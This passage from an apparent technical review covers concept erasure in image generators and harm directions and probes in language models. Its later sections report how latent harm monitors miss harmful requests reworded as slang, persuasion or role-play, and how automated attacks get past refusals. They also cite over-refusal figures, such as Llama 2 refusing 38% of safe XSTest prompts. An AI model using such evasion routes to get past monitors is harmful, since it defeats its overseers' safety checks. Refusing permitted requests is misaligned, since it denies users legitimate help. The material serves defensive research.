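UCE edits only the matrices that produce the keys and values. The developer supplies an erase set, a replacement for each concept in it, and a preserve set. The method then looks for a new matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over the erase set of |W × concept − W_old × replacement|² + sum over the preserve set of |W × concept − W_old × concept|².

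The first part swaps an erased concept for its replacement and the second protects the preserve set, much as in the weight edit from the first section. For a painter's name, the replacement might be "art", and for "nudity" it is an empty prompt. A direct calculation gives the best W in under a minute, without training. The method also adds weak terms that keep the outputs for all directions close to their old values. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that these terms help with preservation and guarantee that the calculation has a solution.

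A simplified edit shows which other inputs such a change affects. Let c be the embedding of the erased name and x the embedding of some other input, both with length 1, and let s be their cosine similarity. The edit replaces x with

x − s × c,

which removes everything in x that points along c. If s is 0.8, x consists of 0.8 along c and 0.6 at right angles to it. The edit leaves only the 0.6, which removes 64% of the squared length. If s is 0.3, the edit removes only 9% of the squared length, and the input keeps about 95% of its length. Strictly, both inputs lose all their likeness to c, but the first had a lot to lose and the second had little.

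UCE's formula behaves the same way when it erases one concept, with no preserve set and only a weak pull towards the old weights. The output for any input then changes by s times the change in the output for the name itself. If the replacement's output is zero, this is exactly the simplified edit.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether x belongs to the category. If "wine glass" has a cosine of 0.8 with "cup", erasing cups will also damage images of wine glasses, which is overreach. If "bicycle" has a cosine of only 0.3 with "vehicle", the generator will still produce bicycles after vehicles are erased, which is a miss. The later layers aren't linear, so an image may not change in proportion to its input, but what the edit affects still depends on closeness to the erased name.

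A preserve set can protect a neighbour, but it also affects everything else nearby. In the table, "cup" is at (1, 0), and each number is the change in an output divided by the change for "cup".

| Input | Position | Nothing preserved | "Wine glass" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Wine glass | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mug | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Bucket | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

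The mug lies between the wine glass and the cup, so protecting the wine glass also protects much of the mug. A developer who wanted to remove mugs would now miss more of them. The bucket, on the other side, changes twice as much as before. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, which leaves more room to protect one thing without disturbing another.

In their own tests of UCE, Gandikota and colleagues found almost no overreach. Using the same ten objects as the ESD paper and no preserve set, they reduced recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%, while recognition of the others rose slightly to 79.8%. But the ten objects include a fish, a church and a golf ball, and hardly any of them is closely related to another.

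Painters' styles are closer together, and the preserve set mattered much more for them. To erase ten painters' styles with almost no effect on painters who were neither erased nor preserved, the researchers had to preserve at least 500 others. Someone erasing "violence" might likewise need to preserve a long list of harmless related concepts, such as surgery and boxing, and could leave some out.

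### Cups, wine glasses and vehicles

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of near and distant cases in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined each of 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials, making each attribute optional, so prompts ranged from "car" to "small red wooden car". This gave 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures for each prompt. They then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check whether the object was there.

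Erasing "car" from an image generator should also remove red cars and small wooden cars, but leave buses. Before editing, CLIP detected the requested object in about 92% of images. After editing, it still detected erased objects in 23% to 34% of images, depending on the method, while its detection rate for objects that should have remained fell to between 53% and 67%. The other three evaluators gave similar results.

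Erasure worked less well on prompts further from the erased name. In one example, after every method, the generator no longer drew a bird when prompted with "a bird" but still drew one for "a red bird". Erasure also damaged other objects, especially those close to the erased name. In the four methods with reported results for this case, erasing "cup" cut the recognition of cups from about 92% to about 10% or less, and of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 48%.

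The researchers also erased the names of whole groups and then asked the generator for pictures of their members. The table shows how often CLIP still recognized the erased group in those pictures, for six of the eleven groups.

| Erased name | Before | After, across six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
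| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on bicycles, and large pizzas still appeared after "food" was erased. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the groups where recognition stayed above 80% after erasure, six in one place and eight of eleven in another. Its full results show seven groups where recognition stayed above 80% with all six methods: vehicles, outdoor objects, animals, sports equipment, food, furniture and appliances. Accessories and electronics were above 80% with some methods and below it with others, and kitchen and indoor objects were well below it.

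The lower figures for those two groups may not mean that erasure worked better. A fork isn't a kind of kitchen, so a model that no longer draws kitchens should still draw forks. CLIP was used to check whether the pictures matched the label "kitchen", and the edits may have removed worktops and cupboards from the background while leaving the forks. Vehicles and food are fairer tests because bicycles are vehicles and pizza is food.

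The contrast between "cup" and "vehicle" matters more to a developer than the averages. Erasing "cup", a specific name, damaged a similar object outside its category, while erasing "vehicle", a general name, hardly affected the objects inside it. "Violence" is also a general name, covering stabbings, riots and threats that may look nothing alike. The study supports this comparison with "vehicle" but doesn't prove it, because it tested only household and similar objects.

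One possible remedy is to erase the members of a category instead of its general name. Saha and colleagues tried this with a couch and a teddy bear, erasing all 63 variants of each, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing the variants one at a time removed the object much more reliably than erasing them all at once. But this remedy requires a list of every member, which a developer can write for combinations of three colours, three sizes and three materials but not for forms of violence.

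### What takes the erased concept's place

Most erasure methods replace every unwanted concept with the same thing, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how much this choice matters. They picked 25 concepts from five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and erased them one at a time, using an empty prompt as the replacement. This mainly damaged the model's ability to generate closely related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made images of other dogs worse but didn't affect most vehicles.

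Nearness didn't fully explain the damage. Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. The model also got worse at drawing two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), whatever the researchers erased. It had drawn them correctly only about 60% of the time before any erasure. Harmless things that a model has learned poorly may therefore be at risk even when they are far from the target.

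The researchers then erased one concept from each group, trying seven replacements for it. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but barely erased the target, since a "waste collection vehicle" looks like a garbage truck. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, the replacement that best preserved other concepts was a close relative, such as a moving van for a garbage truck.

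Bui and colleagues built a method that searches for such a replacement during training. They tested it on the ten objects from the ESD paper, erasing five at once and checking whether the other five still appeared among a classifier's top five guesses. With their method, the other five were recognized in 95.6% of pictures, compared with 97.6% for the original model, 56.1% for ESD and 49.5% for UCE. UCE erased its targets perfectly in this test but harmed the other objects far more than in the tests reported in the UCE paper. Erasing five objects at once instead of one may explain part of the difference, and the two papers may also have used different settings.

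This advice is harder to follow for harmful categories. A moving van is a safe substitute for a garbage truck because both are harmless, but the closest relative of a stabbing that isn't a synonym might be a fistfight, which a developer would also want to suppress. For "nudity", the search chose replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which were less strongly associated with the most sensitive body parts. That is encouraging, but the search selects concepts that differ from the target and are sensitive to the edit. It doesn't require them to be harmless, so somebody still has to check them.

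### Several prototypes instead of one name

If a category has many forms, a developer can give the model several targets. Cai and colleagues do this with "concept prototypes", which are typical directions of change in CLIP's embedding space.

The method starts with 400 prompts about the unwanted concept, each paired with a near-miss prompt that removes the concept and keeps everything else. For example, one prompt describes an adult couple in a dressing room, under overcast light, as an "artistic nude silhouette", and its partner gives them casual clothing. The generator draws four pictures from each prompt, using the same random noise for both prompts in a pair so that the pictures differ as little as possible in other ways. CLIP turns the pictures into embeddings. For each pair, the method subtracts every near-miss embedding from every embedding of the unwanted version, which gives 16 differences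 per pair and 6,400 in all.

K-means then sorts these differences into 16 groups. It assigns each difference to the nearest of 16 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The final centres are the prototypes. Unlike the single summary in psychologists' prototype theory, 16 centres can represent gunfights and riots separately. If the 16 prototypes were at right angles to each other, their average would have a cosine of only 0.25 with each, so removing that average would hardly affect any of them.

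Stable Diffusion takes text embeddings as its input, so the method then adjusts an artificial piece of text for each prototype until CLIP places it as close as possible to the prototype. When a user enters a prompt, the program compares it with all the prototypes and picks the closest. If the similarity reaches a threshold, it subtracts that prototype's contribution at each step:

prediction = no-text + α × (prompt − no-text) − β × (prototype − no-text).

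If no prototype reaches the threshold, the program leaves the prompt unchanged. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value, although that value helps determine how many harmless prompts the method affects.

On the 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, the prototypes reduced the share of images flagged as inappropriate from 35.6% to 5.2%. TRCE, the best of the other methods, reached 5.7%. For violence, the prototypes reduced the rate from 40.1% to 5.8%, compared with 6.2% for TRCE and 6.3% for ESD. Other methods did better in some categories, including illegal activity, where the rate was 3.4% with TRCE and 5.5% with the prototypes.

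A lead of half a percentage point is too small to show that several prototypes work better than one target. Results for the same method differ between papers by far more than that. In the ESD paper, 24% of the images from the same violence prompts were still flagged after the list of twenty harms was erased, while Cai and colleagues report 6.3% for ESD. The papers used different combinations of detectors and perhaps different settings for ESD. Cai and colleagues' table also seems to contain an error, since it lists the same overall rate for Safe Latent Diffusion as for the unedited model, even though Safe Latent Diffusion has far lower rates for self-harm, sexual, shocking and violent content.

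More seriously, the images in this comparison were judged by an automatic detector called Q16, not by people, and Q16 has its own boundary for what is inappropriate. If it recognizes blood more reliably than veiled threats, an edit that removes blood and leaves the threats will get a good score. Q16 would also flag some harmless images, as Schramowski and colleagues found with their detectors. The fall from 35.6% to 5.2% is large enough that the method must have changed a great deal, but it measures agreement with Q16. People would have to label the surviving images to find the miss rate.

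Overreach is even harder to judge, but the words nearest to the prototypes suggest where it might occur. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" concern graffiti, murals or paint, which the researchers attribute to captions that link graffiti with vandalism. Prototypes for "hate" include patriotic images, those for "harassment" include smiles and laughter, and one for "shocking" has "blackhistorymonth" among its nearest words. A request for a street mural or a picture for Black History Month could be close enough to one of these prototypes to trigger the subtraction.

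The paper measures side effects with general image-quality scores and pictures in other artists' styles. On one measure of how far a method's images drift from the original model's, the prototypes scored 45.1 and ESD scored 33.3 (lower is better). These measurements don't show what happens to murals. The researchers could test that by running their method on harmless prompts close to each prototype and asking people to compare the pictures before and after.

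Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Saha and colleagues and Bui and colleagues found similar patterns in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Cai and colleagues also tried two newer models, but only on prompts designed to defeat erasure. Other researchers have applied the older methods to newer systems. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD to flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE as a baseline, but notes that such methods vary in how well they spare unrelated features. A newer generator with a better text encoder might separate cups from wine glasses more reliably, so the exact error rates may not apply to newer models.

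### Erasing members while protecting the parent

Erasing many members of a category can damage a model's ability to draw the category as a whole. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing people as developers erase more celebrities. Each celebrity has a distinctive face, but they all share features the model needs to draw people in general.

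The method has a language model sort the unwanted concepts into groups, each under a parent concept, such as "bird" for macaws, jays and bald eagles. It erases the concepts in each group together by training the image generator to reduce its attention to the parts of a picture where the unwanted thing appears, while also training it on ordinary noise removal for the rest.

The protection for the parent comes from simple algebra. The edit adds two multiplied matrices, A × B, to the original weights. The researchers choose B so that it gives zero for the main directions in the parent's embeddings, then keep it fixed and train only A. For an input h that lies along those directions,

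(W + A × B) × h = W × h + A × 0 = W × h,

so the output for "bird" stays the same whatever the training does to A.

This also limits what the method can erase. Suppose "bird" is a single direction, and "macaw" has a cosine of 0.8 with it. The edit can work only with the part of "macaw" at right angles to "bird", which has a length of 0.6. If "robin" has a cosine of 0.98, that part has a length of only about 0.2. The most typical members may therefore be the hardest to erase without harming the parent category, although the researchers didn't test this.

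Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. A classifier still recognized the erased celebrities 7.5% of the time and the erased objects 4.2% of the time. It recognized the celebrities and objects that were meant to remain 83.4% and 65.0% of the time, compared with 73.6% and 47.9% for UCE, another erasure method. The researchers say their method may work less well when the erased concepts don't fit closely under a shared broader concept.

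A developer who erases macaws wants to keep birds, but one who erases stabbings and riots often wants to remove their parent category, violence, as well. The method could still help if each category had a harmless parent, such as "crowd" for riots and "people with tools" for stabbings. It would then be less likely to erase ordinary crowds and cooks too. But the developer would still have to list every kind of violence, and the method would miss any kind left off the list.

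### When only the combination is harmful

Some pictures are harmful even though everything in them is acceptable on its own. An advertiser may show a child or a cigarette, but many people would object to an advertisement with a child smoking. The man with a bat and the frightened shopkeeper from the first section are another example. To suppress only the harmful picture, an edit would have to suppress the combination without affecting how the model generates each part separately.

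A linear edit such as UCE's sometimes cannot erase a combination of concepts while preserving each concept on its own. Suppose the embedding of "child smoking" were the sum of a, the embedding of "child", and b, the embedding of "cigarette". A linear edit changes the output for a sum by the sum of its changes to the outputs for the parts, so an edit that changes nothing for a or b also changes nothing for a + b.

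A developer could still put the combination in UCE's erase set and both parts in its preserve set. If a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, and the replacement's output is zero, the best compromise under UCE's formula is

new output for "child" = ⅔ × old output for "child" − ⅓ × old output for "cigarette",

and the reverse for "cigarette". The combination keeps a third of its old output. The edit would therefore weaken pictures of a child smoking without removing them, and would also distort ordinary pictures of children.

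Real text encoders do more than add words together. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" produced equal numbers of men and women, while "successful person" produced 88% men, although neither word refers to gender. The phrase had acquired a meaning of its own, as combined categories often do for people, and a developer could in principle target that meaning with an edit.

Saha and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on erasing a combination. Every method they used to erase "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair, which matches only part of the target. Blue furniture is harmless, though, and none of the erasure studies described here isolates a harm that exists only in the combination.

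Erasure can also create combinations that the user didn't request. Saha and colleagues wrote prompts for two objects, specified the colour, size or material of one, and erased that object from the model. As measured with CLIP, the attribute spread to the other object in 35% of pictures from the original model and in 52% to 61% after erasure. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Similarly, if a developer erased "apron", a prompt for a boy beside a butcher's bloodstained apron could produce a bloodstained boy, turning a harmless prompt into a violent picture. Nobody appears to have tested a case like this.

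Near-miss pairs don't solve the problem on their own. If the pair is a child holding a cigarette and a child holding a pencil, the child appears in both pictures and cancels out, leaving a prototype of something like "cigarette". If the second picture is instead an adult holding a cigarette, the prototype is something like "child". Cai and colleagues' threshold could help because it compares the prototype with the whole prompt, but a prompt about an adult smoking might be just as close to the cigarette prototype as one about a child smoking. The program would need a separate check for whether a child and a cigarette were both present and how they were related.

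## What does a harm direction inside a language model pick out?

Erasing "vehicle" left bicycles untouched because the target was a single word. Developers of language models often avoid that problem by computing a direction from harmful and harmless examples. That direction represents whatever differs between the two groups, which may include much besides harm.

### Subtracting one average from another

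The simplest way to compute one, as in the first section's example about gore, is the difference of means:

direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

A new prompt's score is again the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. One natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first for alarming wording and the second for harmful intent. A developer collects blatantly harmful requests, which average (2, 1), and ordinary requests such as recipes, which average (0, 0). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). The halfway point is (1, 0.5), so the cut-off is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the developer replaces the recipes with harmless requests that sound just as alarming, the harmless average becomes (2, 0), the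 direction becomes (0, 1) and the cut-off becomes 0.5.

| Request | Position | Score with ordinary harmless examples (cut-off 2.5) | Score with matched harmless examples (cut-off 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | (2, 1) | 5, flagged | 1, flagged |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | (2, 0) | 4, flagged | 0, passed |
| A polite request for help tricking a relative out of her house | (0, 1) | 1, passed | 1, flagged |
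| A recipe | (0, 0) | 0, passed | 0, passed |

With ordinary harmless examples, the filter wrongly flags the computer question and misses the fraud. The direction gives wording twice as much weight as intent because the harmful and harmless examples differed twice as much in wording. Using matched harmless examples corrects both errors without changing the model or the harmful examples.

The groups can also differ in ways that nobody intended. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while most instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless examples, don't. Checking only for a final full stop would separate the two collections almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before computing any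 directions. A researcher who hadn't noticed this difference could have found a "harm direction" that partly tracked full stops, and it would have performed very well on other prompts from the same two collections.

For *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt is the same request for heirloom tomatoes. This is a much better comparison than cannabis with a random instruction, but the words "illegal" and "cannabis" still appear in only one of the two prompts. Averaging over many pairs should cancel out differences peculiar to one pair, but not words that recur in the harmful prompts.

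### Prompts that only sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has alarming words in both its safe and its unsafe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, some ask about violence in a video game, and others concern historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers changed as few words as possible to make 200 unsafe prompts, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

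Röttger and colleagues designed the prompt set to find out when chatbots refuse harmless requests. With its original built-in instructions, Llama 2, a model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and it treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for drugs. They attributed such refusals to models being oversensitive to particular words. The refusal rates are now dated, but the prompts are still a useful test of directions, because a classifier that relies only on alarming words will struggle with them.

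Researchers usually report the results of these tests as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on a cut-off. In the table above, the direction built from ordinary examples gives the harmful requests scores of 5 and 1 and the harmless ones 4 and 0. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The direction built from matched examples has an AUC of 1. If the test contained only the blatantly harmful request and the recipe, both directions would have an AUC of 1, and the developer couldn't tell which was better.

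Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest in four models and tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its training. The probes learned a weight for each number in the activation instead of subtracting averages, but those weights also define a direction. Their AUCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. The best classifier given only the text, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.73. This gap of 0.15 to 0.20 suggests that the activations contain information about harm that simple counts of letters or words don't capture.

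The probes' advantage over the text classifier was less reliable on OR-Bench, a separate collection whose harmless prompts also sound harmful. The probes' AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, only 0.03 to 0.20 above the classifier's. At their default cut-off, they missed 19% to 41% of the toxic prompts and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. These probes were trained on XSTest's contrasting prompts, so matched examples don't fully solve the problem. Matching removes only the differences that the examples' writers thought of, and OR-Bench's prompts sound harmful in other ways.

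### What else a probe can learn

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much worse results for probes trained on ordinary, unmatched collections of prompts. The probes were nearly always at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but most of the probes missed the majority of prompts in other harmful collections. A probe on Gemma-3-27B, for example, was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from its original collection but recognized none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, where they were 84% to 100% accurate.

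To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes therefore relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests. They also relied on individual words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

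Wang and colleagues see this as a general weakness of probes, but it may have more to do with the training examples. If the harmful prompts in a collection are phrased one way and the harmless ones another, phrasing and intent fit the labels equally well, just as the weather and the tanks did in Yudkowsky's story. Tsatsos's results on XSTest suggest that a probe can learn something better than phrasing when phrasing alone doesn't predict the labels.

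When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. As with typicality, asking a model worked better than measuring its activations. But the researchers used only prompts from standard collections, where harmful and harmless prompts use clearly different words. The models might have done worse on prompts as closely matched as XSTest's.

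### Fifty-five harms and one direction

If harm is several overlapping categories, we might expect a model to have several harm directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. They took 55 subcategories of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate, from an existing list. For each subcategory, they trained a separate probe on ten harmful prompts, with ten prompts from Alpaca as the harmless examples.

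In Llama, the probes' average accuracy on held-out data was 0.90. The researchers also combined all 55 probes into a single classifier, which flagged a prompt if any probe did, and tested it on new material. Its accuracy was 0.65 on harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless school mathematics problems, where guessing would give 0.5. Mathematics problems should be among the easiest harmless prompts to tell from harmful ones.

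Shah and colleagues then measured how many independent directions they needed to reconstruct the 55 probe directions. They used singular value decomposition, which treats each direction as an arrow and finds the line that accounts for the most of the arrows' total squared length, then the next best line at right angles to it, and so on. In all but one of Llama's layers, a single line accounted for at least 95% of that total. On this measure, the probes for racial hate and employment scams pointed in almost the same direction.

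That could mean the model has one general representation of harm. It could also come from the harmless examples that the 55 probes shared. Suppose prompts about weapons average (10, 1, 0) and prompts about scams average (10, 0, 1), where the first number measures how much a prompt differs from an ordinary Alpaca instruction in any respect, including style. If the Alpaca prompts average (0, 0, 0), the two directions are the same as these averages. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, and one line accounts for 99.5% of their squared length. But if each subcategory had its own harmless examples, written in the same style as its harmful prompts and averaging (10, 0, 0), the directions would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

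This explanation is an inference, and the large shared number could still reflect harm. Repeating the calculation with each subcategory's own matched harmless prompts would help settle this. The small differences among the 55 directions don't seem to reflect kinds of harm, because when Shah and colleagues clustered the directions, the clusters matched the list's broader categories no better than chance.

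The scores for individual words also suggest that the probes learned a good deal besides harm. In one layer, the weapons probe's highest-scoring words included "terrorism", but also "Halifax" and "the". In other examples, a probe scored "weapons" 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef sharpening knives and other "cooking weapons", and "threat" 0.85 in a weather report.

The list of harms also has problems. Its 55 subcategories include tax planning (under tailored financial advice), lobbying and adult-themed humour, presumably because a company might not want its chatbot to do these things. Few people would call tax planning harmful, so a probe that detected it perfectly would count as accurate in the study but flag too much by most people's standards.

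### Removing a direction to see what is left

Another way to test whether there is one harm direction is to remove it from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. Shah and colleagues did this for each of their probes, and in Llama the new probes still averaged 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.90 before. Llorente-Saguer did something similar with four small chat models and got nearly the opposite result. After removal, a newly fitted direction had an average AUC of only about 0.60, and in two of the models it was close to chance.

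The two studies removed different directions, which probably explains much of the contrast. In the two-number example, the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 0). Llorente-Saguer's procedure removes everything along the difference between the averages, which moves both to (0, 0). Any direction then gives the two groups the same average score, so a new direction can do little to separate them, even if the model represents harm in several ways. Shah and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had learned. If that were (1, 0), the averages would become (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a new probe could still use the second number to separate the groups. The drop to 0.60 is therefore partly a consequence of the algebra, and the 0.87 shows mainly that the first probe hadn't used every difference between the groups. Neither number measures how many harm directions the model has.

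Park and colleagues separated general from specific harm more directly. They studied three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 matched pairs for each of 11 categories from the same list of harms. They computed a difference of means for each category, and a general harm direction, g, from pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the part of each category's direction that lies along g, much as the simplified edit in the previous section did with an erased name. The remainder, called the category residual, is the part that general harm doesn't account for. For example, if g is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (3, 1), the residual is (0, 1).

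The researchers added these residuals to the models' activations on harmless instructions and asked the models whether the instructions could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer yes much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the rest, including those for malware and fraud, had little effect. Perhaps the residual for malware mostly represents the topic of computers, and g already covers what is harmful about malware. The order of the categories was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

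A filter based on g alone might therefore be worse at catching hate than fraud. Park and colleagues tested the effect of adding a residual and didn't count how many hateful prompts such a filter would miss, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse. They also kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This excludes the prompts that models handle wrongly, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

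Their last experiment suggests that the directions are not fully independent. A residual is at right angles to the general harm direction in the layer where the researchers add it, yet adding it usually made the activations in later layers point more towards general harm. If a developer removes the general harm direction from one layer, later layers may rebuild some of it from what is left.

Finer distinctions also seem harder to detect. In *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' written reasoning, both probes and language models acting as judges became much less accurate when they had to distinguish between more specific kinds of harmful step.

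### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Models refuse most blatantly harmful requests, so a direction computed from those requests may represent the model's upcoming refusal instead of the harm. A refusal direction would be poor at catching harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to filter.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. A chat program adds a few fixed markers after the user's text before the model replies. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the user's text and at the end of the markers, since the model has processed the whole request by both points. They did this for four kinds of request: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it answered, harmful ones it answered, and harmless ones it refused.

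At the end of the user's text, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the markers, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's text and the refusal direction from the end of the markers.

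Another possible explanation for this pattern was that the model's assessment of what was harmful had changed between the two points. To rule this out, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering it along the refusal direction generally did not change the "No", although the same steering made the model refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

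In Park and colleagues' experiment, the gap between judging instructions harmful and refusing them also varied by category. Adding Qwen's residual for hate raised the share of harmless instructions it judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. Adding the residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by just 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1%.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness direction into a filter called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. They tested it on harmful requests that had got past the model by using persuasive arguments. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

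### A retest on reworded requests

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this work on 15 models. They first checked whether the two points in the prompt really carry different information, using the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. Take models A and B, and only those prompts that one refuses and the other answers. For each model, compute the AUC with which its Latent Guard score picks out its own refusals. Then calculate

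AUC for A + AUC for B − 1.

If both scores reflected the same judgment of the prompts and nothing about how either model would respond, they would be wrong for B whenever they were right for A. An AUC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B, and the result would be 0. The measured result was 0.04 at the end of the user's text and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the probability that the model's reply would begin like a refusal gave 0.45. These results support Zhao and colleagues' distinction, though the test would not detect a refusal tendency that all the models shared.

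But a direction can be independent of refusal and still detect harm poorly. Every activation-based monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998 on new prompts like those in its training data. Mishra and colleagues then tried 2,248 reworded prompts. These included harmful requests written in slang or dialect, wrapped in a persuasive argument, or disguised as a role-play or similar trick. They also included harmless requests in the same disguises or with a couple of violent-sounding words added. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's typical AUC fell to 0.62. A classifier that only counted words, trained on more data, reached 0.75 and beat the original Latent Guard in every model.

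Better probes closed the gap but didn't go much further, as the table shows. Every method in it except Llama Guard 3 used 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless training examples and, if it used activations, recorded them at the end of the user's text. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts that each method caught when it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The models' own refusals caught 32%.

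| Method | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

The linear probe did about as well as an equally simple classifier using embeddings from a small, separate text model. Most of what the direction picked out could therefore be detected from the text without looking inside the language model.

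Llama Guard 3 also beat the original Latent Guard in all 15 models, even on persuasive requests, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' results. But they tested only requests that had already got past the model, and they reported accuracy at fixed cut-offs. A filter with a strict cut-off can miss most requests of one kind and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well, so the two results may be compatible.

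Recording Latent Guard's activations just before the reply gave a better filter, which caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. However, this score tracked each model's own decision about whether to answer. Much of the gain also came from replies that an automatic check had wrongly counted as answers because it looked only for standard refusal phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts that the models had supposedly answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals in unusual words.

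### When one direction is good enough

A filter only needs to score most harmful requests above most harmless ones, which it can do without reproducing the structure of the harm category. Llorente-Saguer provides the best evidence that a single direction is enough for this. He computed a difference of means for each of 12 small models, using just 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The average AUC was 0.975, even though the test included XSTest's safe prompts and two collections of harmful requests not used to compute the direction. The method takes a fraction of a second to fit and uses activations that the model computes anyway.

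Such a direction can also remain useful in later models built from the one it came from. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to models derived from those four. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.03. So a developer might not need to collect new examples for every release.

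The evidence for steering is more mixed. When Shah and colleagues steered Llama away from the dominant line through their 55 directions, the share of safe replies to one set of harmful requests rose from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of general ability. The same steering cut the success rate of an automated attack that searches for ways around a model's refusals from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2, the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering.

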